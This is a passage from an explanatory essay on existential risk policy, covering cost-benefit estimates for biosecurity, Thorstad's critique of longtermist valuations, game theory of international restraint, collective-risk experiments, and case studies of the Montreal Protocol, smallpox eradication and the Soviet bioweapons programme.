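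Their conclusion about priorities within biosecurity is more robust. Using the same $250 billion to prevent small attacks would cost at least $25 million per life-year, so even the discounted extinction estimates compare well. The table is also pessimistic in one respect, because it counts the whole sum as spending on extinction alone. The same clinics and laboratories would also detect ordinary outbreaks, and the World Bank expected them to prevent at least a fifth of pandemics.

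The third method shows why extreme losses can dominate such a calculation. In the records of chemical and biological terrorism, an attack that kills ten times as many people is only about three times rarer. Each tenfold increase in size therefore adds about three times as much to the average death toll as the one before, and most of the expected deaths come from disasters that have never happened. Martin Weitzman's "dismal theorem" of 2009 holds that when the distribution of losses has a fat enough tail, as statisticians call this pattern, and the worst case is catastrophic, extreme outcomes can overwhelm everything else in a cost-benefit analysis. According to Leigh, Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck found that disasters can reduce welfare far more than the average fall in consumption suggests, especially once the analysis includes lost lives.

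The benefit of prevention to people alive today is still limited, because a disaster cannot kill more people than exist. Jones reached his large numbers without using Weitzman's theorem. The value of preventing one catastrophe also depends partly on how likely the others are, since people saved by better biosecurity may still die in a nuclear war.

### If future people count

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. With 8 billion people alive, the second outcome would kill 7.92 billion, and the third would kill 80 million more. Measured by deaths, the difference between the first and second outcomes is about a hundred times greater than the difference between the second and third. Parfit thought the difference between the second and third was much greater,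 because survivors could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time.

People who accept the total view will generally agree with him, and people who hold a person-affecting view generally will not. Public opinion seems to depend on how researchers ask the question. Shulman and Thornley cite a 2019 survey by Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber in which only 23% of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to think about long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

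Counting future people makes prevention look extremely cheap. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill put the expected cost of early efforts to detect asteroids at 14 cents per life saved. Thorstad (2023) quotes this figure in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* to question such calculations. In a more modest example from Jones's model, the best level of spending rises from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5% if people also care about one future generation as large as the present population.

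Discounting can remove most of the estimated value of prevention. Governments discount future benefits because money can earn a return elsewhere and because people prefer benefits sooner. A 7% annual rate cuts the value of a benefit roughly in half over ten years and divides it by almost 900 over a century. Even at 1% a year, a constant annual benefit that lasts forever is worth only about 100 years of that benefit. Millett and Snyder-Beattie found that rates between 1% and 5% reduced the value of preventing extinction by three to five orders of magnitude. But if a government did not discount future lives at all, its analysis could justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now.

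Shulman and Thornley give longtermism only a limited role in government policy. One reason is that, they argue, ordinary cost-benefit analysis would lower existential risk almost as much as a policy devoted to future generations, because the best measures for protecting the future also save many lives soon, and further measures reduce the risk by less. For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered germ infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak ends in existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. A programme that halves the chance of an outbreak removes half a percentage point. If another programme has already halved the chance that an outbreak ends in catastrophe, the first removes only a quarter of a point.

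Longtermists could still try to persuade their fellow citizens to pay for goods that mainly help later generations, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges and still respect its voters' wishes. Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to commit to not pushing governments further than cost-benefit analysis and citizens' generosity allow.

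It is a sensible political compromise, but the claim that it would achieve "almost as much" rests on made-up numbers like those in the germ example. The two policies would also rank the dangers differently. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5% and the chance of an existential catastrophe from one at about 0.1%, so a government that cared mainly about the far future would move money from reducing nuclear risk to reducing risks from AI and biology.

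### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the total view for the sake of argument and still doubts that prevention has enormous value. In Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, the central argument uses a simple model. Suppose that every century humanity survives has the same value v, and that every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

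v(1 − r) / r

The future is worth only four centuries like this one if existential risk is 20% per century, but nearly a thousand if the risk is 0.1%.

Suppose we can remove a fraction f of this century's risk and none of the later risk. Our chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving the century is worth v / r, counting this century and any that follow, so the gain is f × v whatever the size of r. When the risk is high, there is more of it to remove but a shorter expected future to save, and the two effects cancel. Halving the risk is therefore worth half a century of human life whether it starts at 20% or at 2%. A cut of one percentage point, by contrast, is worth less when the risk is high.

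A brighter future changes the result less than one might expect. If each century is better than the last by the same amount, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth half a century when r is 20% and 50 centuries when r is 0.2%. If all centuries are instead equally valuable, a 10% cut in the risk of every future century is worth only five-ninths of a century when r is 20%.

Prevention is worth much more if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and then falls to 0.1% for good. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 16 centuries, or about 160 if the later risk is 0.01%. Thorstad compares this to a person who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend but can expect a long life afterwards, and who should therefore take great precautions. If the danger lasted all year, the person would almost certainly die anyway and would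 do better to enjoy the time left.

Thorstad sees little reason to expect the danger to pass so quickly. Closer international union would help, since a united humanity would weigh everyone's deaths, not only those of one nation's citizens. But a country with 5% of the world's people already counts a twentieth of the harm, so union could make prevention at most 20 times more important to it. Thorstad also considers Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that richer societies gain less from extra consumption and so put more into safety. It ties risk to consumption, whereas the dangers people fear most come from technology. It also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, which free riding makes unlikely.

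*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum post written in reply, objects to the assumption that the risk is constant. Nuclear war can happen in any year for as long as the weapons exist, but the arrival of AI more capable than people might be a single transition that humanity either survives or does not. Some feared technologies may also turn out to be impossible, in which case they never posed a danger. The post estimates a 5–10% chance that something, such as a benign AI or settlement in space, will secure humanity's long-term survival.

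That chance would be enough to weaken the objection. Someone who gave only a 5% probability to the two-century case with a later risk of 0.01% would value the 10% cut at about eight centuries, nearly all of it from that case. However, the post describes the 5–10% as a subjective judgement, so the reply replaces one guess with another. Thorstad's argument still rules out the assumption that any small reduction in risk secures a vast future. Bostrom calculated that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. Thorstad replies that even a chance that small of surviving for a billion years would require a risk below about two in a million per century, far lower than the 10–20% that many people in the field expect this century.

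The same reasoning weakens the undiscounted figures for biosecurity. Thorstad recalculates them on the assumption that total extinction risk stays at 20% per century and the $250 billion reduces only this century's biological risk. The method based on past wars then gives a cost of $35,000–100,000 per life-year, instead of $18–50, and the survey method gives $250–1,000. (Thorstad uses 0.5% as the survey's lowest risk, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie give 0.05%. Correcting this raises the top of the survey range to about $10,000.) By comparison, the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

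The objection is much weaker against estimates that count only the living. The benefits Shulman and Thornley count arrive within ten years, and the people in Jones's model care only about their own lives. In that model, a higher risk makes prevention more valuable, and doubling the risk raises the best level of spending by about half.

### What governments and donors spend

Spending totals are hard to compare, because each covers a different set of activities and some are several years old.

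| What the money pays for | Amount per year | Year | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the biological weapons treaty | Under $1 million | 2017 | A three-person support unit |
| The international chemical weapons organisation | About $77 million | 2017 | The whole budget, with more than 450 posts |
| US health security | Almost $13 billion | 2017 | All related federal programmes, as projected |
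| US biosecurity | About $3 billion | 2019 | What Shulman and Thornley class as biosecurity |
| Reducing existential risk from AI, worldwide | A little over $100 million | 2024 | One analyst's estimate from grant databases |

The first three figures come from Millett and Snyder-Beattie. The two US totals are only two years apart but differ by a factor of more than four, so the total depends heavily on what one counts as protection against biological danger. Neither measures spending on existential risk. Shulman and Thornley say that much of the $3 billion is poorly suited to the most extreme threats, and that funding to prevent pandemics had not risen much since then, despite COVID-19.

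The AI figure comes from Stephen McAleese, a software engineer, and appears in DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a New York Times column reprinted in 2025. The column puts spending at 0.03% of the roughly $300 billion that 1% of US GDP would provide. This understates the gap because it compares worldwide spending with US GDP alone. But the spending count comes from grant databases and probably misses most of what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, which makes the gap look larger. Including company spending would have to multiply the total many times over to bring it near $300 billion.

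### Whether more money would help

The argument that spending on prevention is too low rests on the size of the danger and the value of the lives at stake. Even if that argument is right, more money would help only if somebody could use it to lower the risk.

Estimates of these probabilities vary widely, and critics often say they are invented. Martin Hellman puts the chance of nuclear war between the United States and Russia through one route, a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962, at 0.02% to 0.5% a year. The estimates of biological extinction risk in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's article differ by a factor of more than 10,000. Millett and Snyder-Beattie reply that when an estimate is very close to zero, doubt about it should usually raise our assessment of the risk, because the true value could be much higher but only slightly lower. Shulman and Thornley reply that their test needs only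 a modest reduction in risk, so the exact total matters little.

Both replies have some merit, but neither addresses the second unknown, which is how much a given amount of spending would reduce the risk. Even if we knew that the risk was 2%, we could still have no idea whether a billion dollars would lower it to 1.9%. Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable AI risk, but he chose that figure to set a scale and does not suggest what the money would buy. A field with $100 million a year could not sensibly absorb 3,000 times as much at once, because it would first need trained people and projects worth funding.

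Some spending could do harm. Thorstad notes that Ord and others oppose research on deflecting asteroids because the same technology could direct one towards Earth. Other steps would help and need hardly any money, such as taking missiles off hair-trigger alert and keeping AI out of nuclear command, both on Shulman and Thornley's list. The main obstacles to these are military doctrine and distrust between rivals.

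The evidence for more spending is strongest where the sums are small and their use is clear. Millett and Snyder-Beattie observe that the number of people working on biological weapons risks could grow many times over for much less than the cost of strengthening the world's health systems. They also recommend funding better research on the risks before governments commit large sums based on estimates as uncertain as their own.

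## Which risks need every state to cooperate, and which need only one?

One rich country could push an asteroid off course and protect everybody, whatever other governments did. Eradicating a disease requires almost every government to cooperate, because the last country with cases can reinfect the rest. Both are global public goods, but how much cooperation each needs depends on how countries' efforts combine.

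### Sums, weakest links and best shots

Economists used to assume that the level of a public good was the sum of what everyone contributed. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer described two other possibilities. With a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution sets the level that everyone enjoys. With a best-shot good, the largest contribution does. Suppose five countries contribute 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 units of effort:

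| Type of good | What sets the level | Level | Level if the smallest contributor adds one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed effort | The total | 20 | 21 |
| Weakest link | The smallest effort | 1 | 2 |
| Best shot | The largest effort | 10 | 10 |

In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett adds mutual restraint, or agreeing on what states should not do. In *Global and Regional Public Goods*, Sandler (1998) proposed principles for designing international bodies to deal with problems that cross borders in these ways.

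Free riding should be least common with weakest-link goods, because a country that contributes less than the others lowers the level of the good for everyone, including itself. It should be most common with best-shot goods, where every effort except the largest is wasted. Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* strongly confirmed this pattern in games where players took turns.

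Free riding on a best-shot good does little harm if one country still supplies it. But when several countries could supply it, each may wait for another to do so. Anomaly (2009), in a review of *Why Cooperate?*, notes that leaders would rather leave the cost to other capable countries, so the world tends to get too little even of these goods.

### Matching the types to the dangers

Asteroid deflection is the standard example of a best-shot good. NASA tested the method in 2022, when its DART spacecraft hit a small asteroid and changed its orbit. Even if one state can do the job alone, other countries would still care how it did so. A large asteroid discovered late might require a nuclear explosive, and the Arms Control Association's *Planetary Defense* warns that such a nuclear programme would severely challenge legal limits that keep nuclear rivalry stable. A failed attempt could also move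 the impact from one country to another, and Seamone, a lawyer, discusses whether the government responsible would be liable.

The law might not stop a state from deflecting an asteroid on its own in an emergency. Arms Control Law's *Planetary Defense and International Law* (2018) reports that at least one nuclear power has indicated it would probably "launch first, litigate second". Deflection would then still need only one state, but other countries would have no say in a decision that put them at risk.

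Eradicating polio is a weakest-link good. Failed states can be the weak links, so richer countries have a selfish reason to help them, and Barrett suggests that a stable community of states might itself be a collective good. Containing a new pathogen is less clearly a weakest-link good. An outbreak anywhere can spread, but a country with good hospitals and plenty of tests protects its own people even when its neighbours have neither. Developing a vaccine is closer to a best-shot good, because one laboratory's success can serve everyone if it shares the result.

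How much states limit warming depends on their combined cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. Large emitters have to take part, while Monaco and Montenegro, in Anomaly's example, emit too little to matter. The total alone is misleading, however, if warming beyond some threshold would cause a sudden jump in damage. Cuts that keep warming just below that threshold would then prevent far more damage than cuts of the same size at other levels of warming.

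Refraining from a dangerous technology is a case of mutual restraint. *Cooperate or perish*, a Vision of Earth blog post that applies these types to existential risks, instead treats it as a weakest-link good, because one country that allowed research on biological weapons could endanger everyone. It predicts similar risks from AI and nanotechnology. But countries with poor disease surveillance usually lack money or trained staff, which others can provide, whereas aid is unlikely to dissuade a country from a secret weapons programme because it wants the weapon.

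Such a ban also probably doesn't need every state to take part. Only states able to develop a technology can break a ban on it, and the post shifts from requiring every member to requiring "every major player". Few states can develop nuclear weapons, but probably many more could engineer viruses, given how cheaply researchers made horsepox.

### When one state can act for everyone

Restraint becomes harder as more states acquire a capability, even if all of them mean well. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose some action would do more harm than good, and each state that could take it has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is worthwhile. If n states are capable, the chance that at least one acts is

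1 − 0.95ⁿ

If each state independently has a 5% chance of acting, the chance that at least one acts is about 40% with ten states and 64% with twenty. The state that acts will usually be the one with the most optimistic estimate, so its judgement is a poor guide.

One remedy for the unilateralist's curse is for each state to hold back unless most of the others agree. Requiring unanimity would be too strict, because the most pessimistic state could block an action worth taking. The curse is weaker if governments rely on the same evidence, since they will tend to make the same mistakes and adding more governments increases the risk only slightly.

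One state could probably carry out solar geoengineering alone. By some estimates, a modest programme would cost a few billion dollars a year, which many governments could afford. Suppose four countries would like 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 °C of cooling. The country that wants 1 °C can spray aerosols until it gets that much, which leaves the other three with more cooling than they want. Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman call this the free-driver problem, because it is the opposite of free riding.

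In practice, a free driver would need power as well as money. It would have to keep aircraft flying for many years while other governments objected and possibly threatened sanctions or force. A small state might be able to pay for the programme but not withstand that pressure.

### Enforcement and assurance

Whether states can restrain themselves depends on what each would gain by going ahead while the others hold back. In the table below, two states, A and B, each choose whether to build a dangerous weapon. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

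| | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If state B restrains, state A gets 4 by building and 3 by restraining. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and 0 by restraining. The same is true for B, so each state is better off building whatever the other does. Both therefore build and get 1 each, when they could have restrained and got 3 each. A promise to restrain achieves nothing, because each state would gain by breaking it. Barrett (1999) writes that when states play this game only once, the absence of a central authority is fatal to the collective good.

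Now suppose that a state that builds alone gets only 2, perhaps because the weapon is expensive and makes everyone less safe:

| | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A builds** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who need one another to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. A state now does best to restrain if the other restrains, and to build if the other builds. If A thinks B will restrain with probability q, restraining is worth 3q to A and building is worth 2q + (1 − q), so A should restrain if q is more than one half. Inspections that reassure both sides may therefore be enough, without punishment.

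A penalty can turn the first game into the second. If a state that holds back can impose a loss of 2 on one that builds alone, the payoff for building alone falls from 4 to 2. Barrett and Dannenberg say in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) that the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions on non-members worked this way. Anomaly adds that the chemicals banned by the protocol had cheap substitutes, so countries gave up little by joining.

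An arms race can resemble a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that nuclear weapons make war unwinnable because both sides would suffer unacceptable damage. If so, a state that already has a secure arsenal gains little from more warheads, and the race looks like a stag hunt in which fear keeps both sides building. A prisoner's dilemma is a better model of a race for a technology that might give its first owner a lasting lead.

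It is hard to tell from outside whether two rivals are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. A government that prefers mutual restraint, as in a stag hunt, will still build weapons if it believes its rival would build them regardless, as in a prisoner's dilemma. The rival may then see the new weapons as evidence of hostility and build its own. Reliable inspections would help to distinguish the two cases, because they should be enough to end a race driven only by fear, whereas a state seeking an advantage would also have to expect some loss if it were caught.

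### Experiments on avoiding a shared loss

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) tested whether groups would pay towards a shared target when missing it put every member's remaining money at risk. Each group had six players with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, players anonymously put €0, €2 or €4 into a climate account, which needed to reach €120 by the end, an average of €20 per player. If the group reached the target, players kept the money they had left, and the account paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If the group missed it, players lost what they had left with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version of the experiment.

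In the 90% version of the experiment, five of the ten groups reached the target, and Inter Press Service reported that they barely made it. Most groups in the experiment as a whole failed, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a study that repeated the 90% version.

A player who paid a fair share in a successful group kept €20. If nobody paid anything, players would keep an average of €4 at a 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. Only the 90% version therefore gave players a strong selfish reason to reach the target, and groups that failed in the 10% version may have been sensible. Milinski told Inter Press Service that people "do not act rationally, even to protect their own interest". This seems too harsh even for the 90% version, because a player who expects the others to pay nothing cannot meet the €120 target with €40 and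 does best to pay nothing too.

Barrett and Dannenberg recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg to play a game in groups of ten, with ten groups in each of four versions. Players could communicate, and the versions differed in how much they knew about the danger. A student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. In the basic version, each student lost €15 unless the group bought at least 150 chips.

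In the other versions, the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20, the threshold anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, or both could vary. A spinning wheel settled the unknown figures after everyone had paid. Before buying, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged an individual contribution, but neither was binding.

| What players did not know | Average target proposed | Average chips bought by the group | Groups that avoided the loss |
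|---|---|---|---|
| Neither figure was uncertain | 151.9 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 149.1 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 166.3 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Size of the loss and threshold | 167.0 | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

The incentives explain most of this. When the threshold is 150, a fair share is 15 chips, which cost €6. If the other nine students buy theirs, the tenth would save €6 by buying none but lose €15. The threat of that loss makes the game a stag hunt, in which each student does best to buy a fair share if the others do.

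When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, buying all the cheap chips brings the group only to 100. Each chip after that costs €1 and lowers the chance of losing €15 by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each student. With the €0.05 payment, the chip is worth €0.20 to its buyer and €2 to the group. The group should buy it, but no student has a selfish reason to, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

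When students knew the threshold for catastrophe, 98% contributed at least as much as they had pledged, but when they did not know it, 82% contributed less than they had pledged. That share was 75% when the size of the loss was uncertain too. This suggests that governments could cooperate while disagreeing about how bad a catastrophe would be, if they agreed on where the danger began and had the means to stay clear of it.

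Knowledge of the threshold may have to be very precise. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes a later experiment in which Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range of possible thresholds. No group avoided the loss when the threshold could be anywhere between 140 and 160 chips, but four groups in ten did when the range was 145 to 155.

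Hurlstone and colleagues then tested warnings that arrived halfway through a ten-round game. They divided 240 people into groups of six and gave each player $40. Most groups began by knowing only that the target lay somewhere between $0 and $240. Some learned before the sixth round that it lay in a narrower range. The researchers compared the versions by asking how many groups had contributed at least $120, the average target:

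| What groups knew about the target | Groups that contributed at least $120 |
|---|---|
| $120 from the start | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | 30% |
| $84–156 from the sixth round | 40% |
| $108–132 from the sixth round | 70% |

The increase from 30% to 70% is large, but each version had only ten groups and the difference was not statistically significant.

### How far students can stand for states

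Players in these games risked a few tens of euros or dollars of their own money for an hour or so. Heads of government negotiate for years, risk other people's money and have to satisfy voters and legislatures. They can also write treaties with penalties, which the players could not. We therefore cannot use the experiments to estimate how likely a treaty is to fail. They are better evidence about incentives, because changing one feature of the game changed behaviour roughly as theory predicts. Theory was less accurate about the amounts. It predicted that students facing an uncertain threshold would buy nothing, but they bought almost 80 chips per group.

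States are also much less equal than Barrett and Dannenberg's players. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Alessandro Tavoni and others in which software made three poor players pay the maximum for three rounds while three rich players paid nothing. Once the players could choose, the rich kept paying much less. When players could make non-binding pledges, the rich offered to make up the difference, the poor trusted them, and groups succeeded far more often.

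Barrett and Dannenberg suggested in 2012 that countries might emit more in 2020 than they had promised under the Copenhagen Accord, because students in their experiment had contributed less than they pledged. In 2019 the UN Environment Programme projected that the G20 economies would together slightly outperform their 2020 pledges, though several members would miss theirs. The experiment was a better guide to the size of the pledges, which were too small to meet the Accord's 2 °C goal.

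### What theories of international relations predict

The payoff tables rest on assumptions about states' aims, but scholars of international relations disagree about what those aims are and whether they can change. *International Cooperation Against Existential Risks*, a forum post by a doctoral student in the field, summarises the three main schools of thought.

Realists expect little lasting cooperation. With no authority above them, states must look after their own survival and can never be certain of one another's intentions. They worry about cheating and about relative gains, or how much they gain compared with their rivals. Concern about relative gains can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each state in the second table subtracts half of the other's payoff from its own. Mutual restraint is then worth 1.5 to each, while building alone is worth 2, so each has a reason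 to build. On this view, an arms agreement can last only if each side can verify the other's compliance and neither falls behind the other.

Neoliberal institutionalists are more hopeful because states deal with each other repeatedly and can gain from cooperation even when a partner gains more. If a state cheats, its partner may stop restraining itself. Suppose two states play the prisoner's dilemma in the first table repeatedly, each round counts for 80% as much as the one before, and both build forever once either discovers cheating. A state does not gain by cheating if the other discovers it within four rounds, but it does gain if the cheating stays hidden for five. Institutions can help by detecting cheating sooner, and by linking issues so that a state that breaks an arms agreement also faces higher tariffs.

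Repeated dealings between states offer less protection against existential risks. States can deter cheating by threatening to retaliate later, but no one could retaliate after an extinction. A state that expected a new weapon to give it permanent dominance would also have little reason to fear its rivals' response. For such technologies, inspectors would have to detect cheating before it succeeded.

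Constructivists argue that states' interests depend partly on shared ideas. Alexander Wendt describes three cultures of international politics, in which states see one another as enemies, rivals or friends, and cooperation is easiest among friends. Great powers in the nineteenth century often considered colonies part of their national interest, but few states would say so today. According to the post, a moral taboo against chemical weapons led to the treaty that bans them. In the tables, a norm like this can lower the payoff for building alone, because the state that builds loses standing or comes to regard the weapon as wrong. The theory is less helpful for predicting which norms will take hold, or whether they will do so before a dangerous technology spreads.

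The post recommends shaping norms early and working through companies, laboratories and scientists, who are often freer to cooperate than governments. It also recommends policies that take as little economic and military power from states as possible. This is easy for disease surveillance or an asteroid search, but much harder for a ban on a powerful technology, because states usually want the technology for the power that a ban would make them give up.

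## Has international cooperation reduced dangers of this kind before?

States have signed more than 250,000 treaties, and researchers have measured the effects of very few. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest attempt to combine this research. It screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies that estimated a treaty's effects statistically. Only 82 of those studies gave enough detail for their results to be pooled, and these provided 199 estimates covering 53 treaties.

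Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. In the other five fields (the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security), the pooled results showed no significant effect in the intended direction. Some treaties were associated with worse outcomes. For example, countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had more child labour afterwards. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, suggests this is because repressive governments sign such treaties for diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them.

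The researchers also compared complaint procedures, oversight, transparency rules and enforcement as ways of getting states to keep their commitments. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. Enforcement here means that a court, committee or other legal authority can impose a specific consequence, such as a financial sanction or expulsion. Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers, told Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that trade and finance treaties worked with or without it. Trade may need less formal enforcement because each side wants something from the other. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* contrasts this with human rights, where one government gains little from another's compliance.

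Timing also mattered, with the largest effects found in studies that looked for a change when states signed. Hoffman's own article for Democracy Without Borders, *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, reports much smaller effects at ratification and none when treaties came into force. He infers that negotiation changes behaviour more than law does. But governments may sign after they have already decided to change course, in which case the treaty did not cause the change.

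### Problems with the method

The researchers combined studies of subjects as different as tariffs and torture by converting every result into a Z-statistic, which is an estimate divided by its standard error. A large Z can therefore mean a large effect or a small one measured very precisely.

States also choose which treaties to join, and this is harder to correct for. Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016), in *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, tested how badly this can mislead researchers. They added membership of the World Trade Organization (WTO) or its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, as a variable in 94 statistical models. The models came from 16 published studies of outcomes that trade rules should barely affect, such as torture, literacy and whether a country has a legislature. Membership appeared to have a statistically significant effect in about 34% of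 the models, when chance alone would produce about 10%. Membership of a treaty on trade in endangered species gave similarly high rates, and the usual statistical corrections didn't solve the problem.

This casts some doubt on the best results in Hoffman's review. Two of the largest intended effects Poirier and Hoffman report are that the General Agreement reduced child labour and eased migration, and these look similar to the effects that Chaudoin and colleagues found and distrusted. The bias is a weaker defence of the other treaties, because countries that would have complied anyway are the most likely to join, which should usually make a treaty look better than it is.

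A null result can still be wrong for other reasons. Every UN member except the United States has joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child, so there are almost no non-members to compare members with. Poirier and Hoffman concede that some treaties may lack rigorous studies. Their review also excluded agreements between only two countries, including every bilateral arms treaty between Washington and Moscow.

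The review gives good reason to doubt that a treaty will work merely because states have signed it. It is less useful for judging whether cooperation can prevent a global catastrophe, because one agreement that did so would outweigh dozens of failures. We have to look at individual cases to judge that.

| Danger | What states agreed | What outsiders could measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of the ozone layer | Binding cuts in named chemicals, from 1987 | Production, and the gases in the air | Near-complete phase-out, slow recovery |
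| Smallpox | A joint programme under the World Health Organization (WHO) | Cases of disease | No natural case since 1977 |
| Biological weapons | A ban without inspections, in 1972 | Very little | A secret Soviet programme that lasted about two decades |
| Large asteroids | Very little, since the US led the search | Orbits | Over 90% of those above 1 km located by 2011 |
| Nuclear arsenals | Treaties between two states, and informal pledges | Missiles and bombers, but few warheads | World total down from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 |

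### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later changes turned this into a near-total ban, and a new fund helped poorer countries convert their factories. *Lessons for COP30*, an Earth.Org article that is otherwise pessimistic about environmental treaties, reports that 98% of ozone-destroying substances have been phased out. The gases last for decades, so the ozone over Antarctica will probably not regain its 1980 level until the 2060s.

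We can only model what would have happened without the Montreal Protocol. Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA simulated a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3% a year, and about two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. That probably overstates the treaty's effect, because some countries had already banned CFCs in spray cans and would presumably have done more as the damage grew. CFCs are also strong greenhouse gases, so phasing them out slowed warming as well. *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World Twice* (Zaelke, 2026) credits the treaty with both benefits.

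Economic conditions were unusually favorable for phasing out CFCs. A small number of companies made most of the world's supply, with the American firm DuPont making about a quarter, and these companies could also sell the substitutes. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the phase-out would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it benefits of more than $3 trillion, or more than $1 trillion even if no other country took part. The United States, as the largest producer, therefore had little reason to free ride, and the trade restrictions discussed earlier put pressure on countries with weaker motives.

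Cheating was also fairly easy to detect. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had risen since about 2012. Measurements from Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China without anyone needing permission to enter a Chinese factory. Emissions fell again soon afterwards.

The ozone case is more relevant to unprecedented risks than one might expect, because governments acted on a chemical theory and some early measurements, before anyone could show widespread harm to people. Their original target was too weak, but the damage built up over decades, so they had time to tighten the rules repeatedly. Governments would not have that time if an engineered germ escaped from a laboratory.

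### Smallpox

Smallpox killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century. In 1958 the Soviet Union proposed that the WHO eradicate it, and member states agreed a year later but contributed little money. A better-funded campaign began in 1967, when there were still more than 10 million cases a year, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. That campaign cost about $300 million, most of it paid by the countries that had the disease. No treaty required any of this, so a review of treaties alone would leave out a major success of international cooperation.

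The biology of smallpox helped the eradication campaign a great deal, because the virus had no animal host and its rash made patients easy to identify. It also helped that the freeze-dried vaccine survived in hot climates and that the rival superpowers both wanted to eradicate the disease. The Soviet Union donated much of the vaccine, and American epidemiologists worked in many of the affected countries. Each side could check progress by counting cases, and neither gained a military advantage over the other by helping.

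The smallpox campaign depended heavily on trial and error. Planners first aimed to vaccinate at least 80% of each population, but in crowded parts of India the disease persisted even where they reached that figure. In eastern Nigeria, a team that was short of vaccine searched for cases and vaccinated the people around them, which stopped the outbreaks with far fewer doses. This became the standard method. Eradication is good evidence that nearly every state can cooperate on a weakest-link problem, but because the campaign could learn from its failures, it is weak evidence about dangers that allow no second attempt. It might be a fair model for containing an engineered pandemic that began slowly and had visible symptoms.

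### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and was one of the three governments that kept its official texts. Soon afterwards it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that used work on medicines and vaccines to hide a weapons programme. The wider programme employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said that the country had stockpiled tonnes of smallpox virus. If so, it was preparing to use smallpox as a weapon just after helping to eradicate it, when most countries were ending vaccination.

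The convention had no inspectors. A state that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found the story plausible. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the violation in 1992. Russia then agreed to let American and British experts visit its sites, but the arrangement broke down before they saw the military ones.

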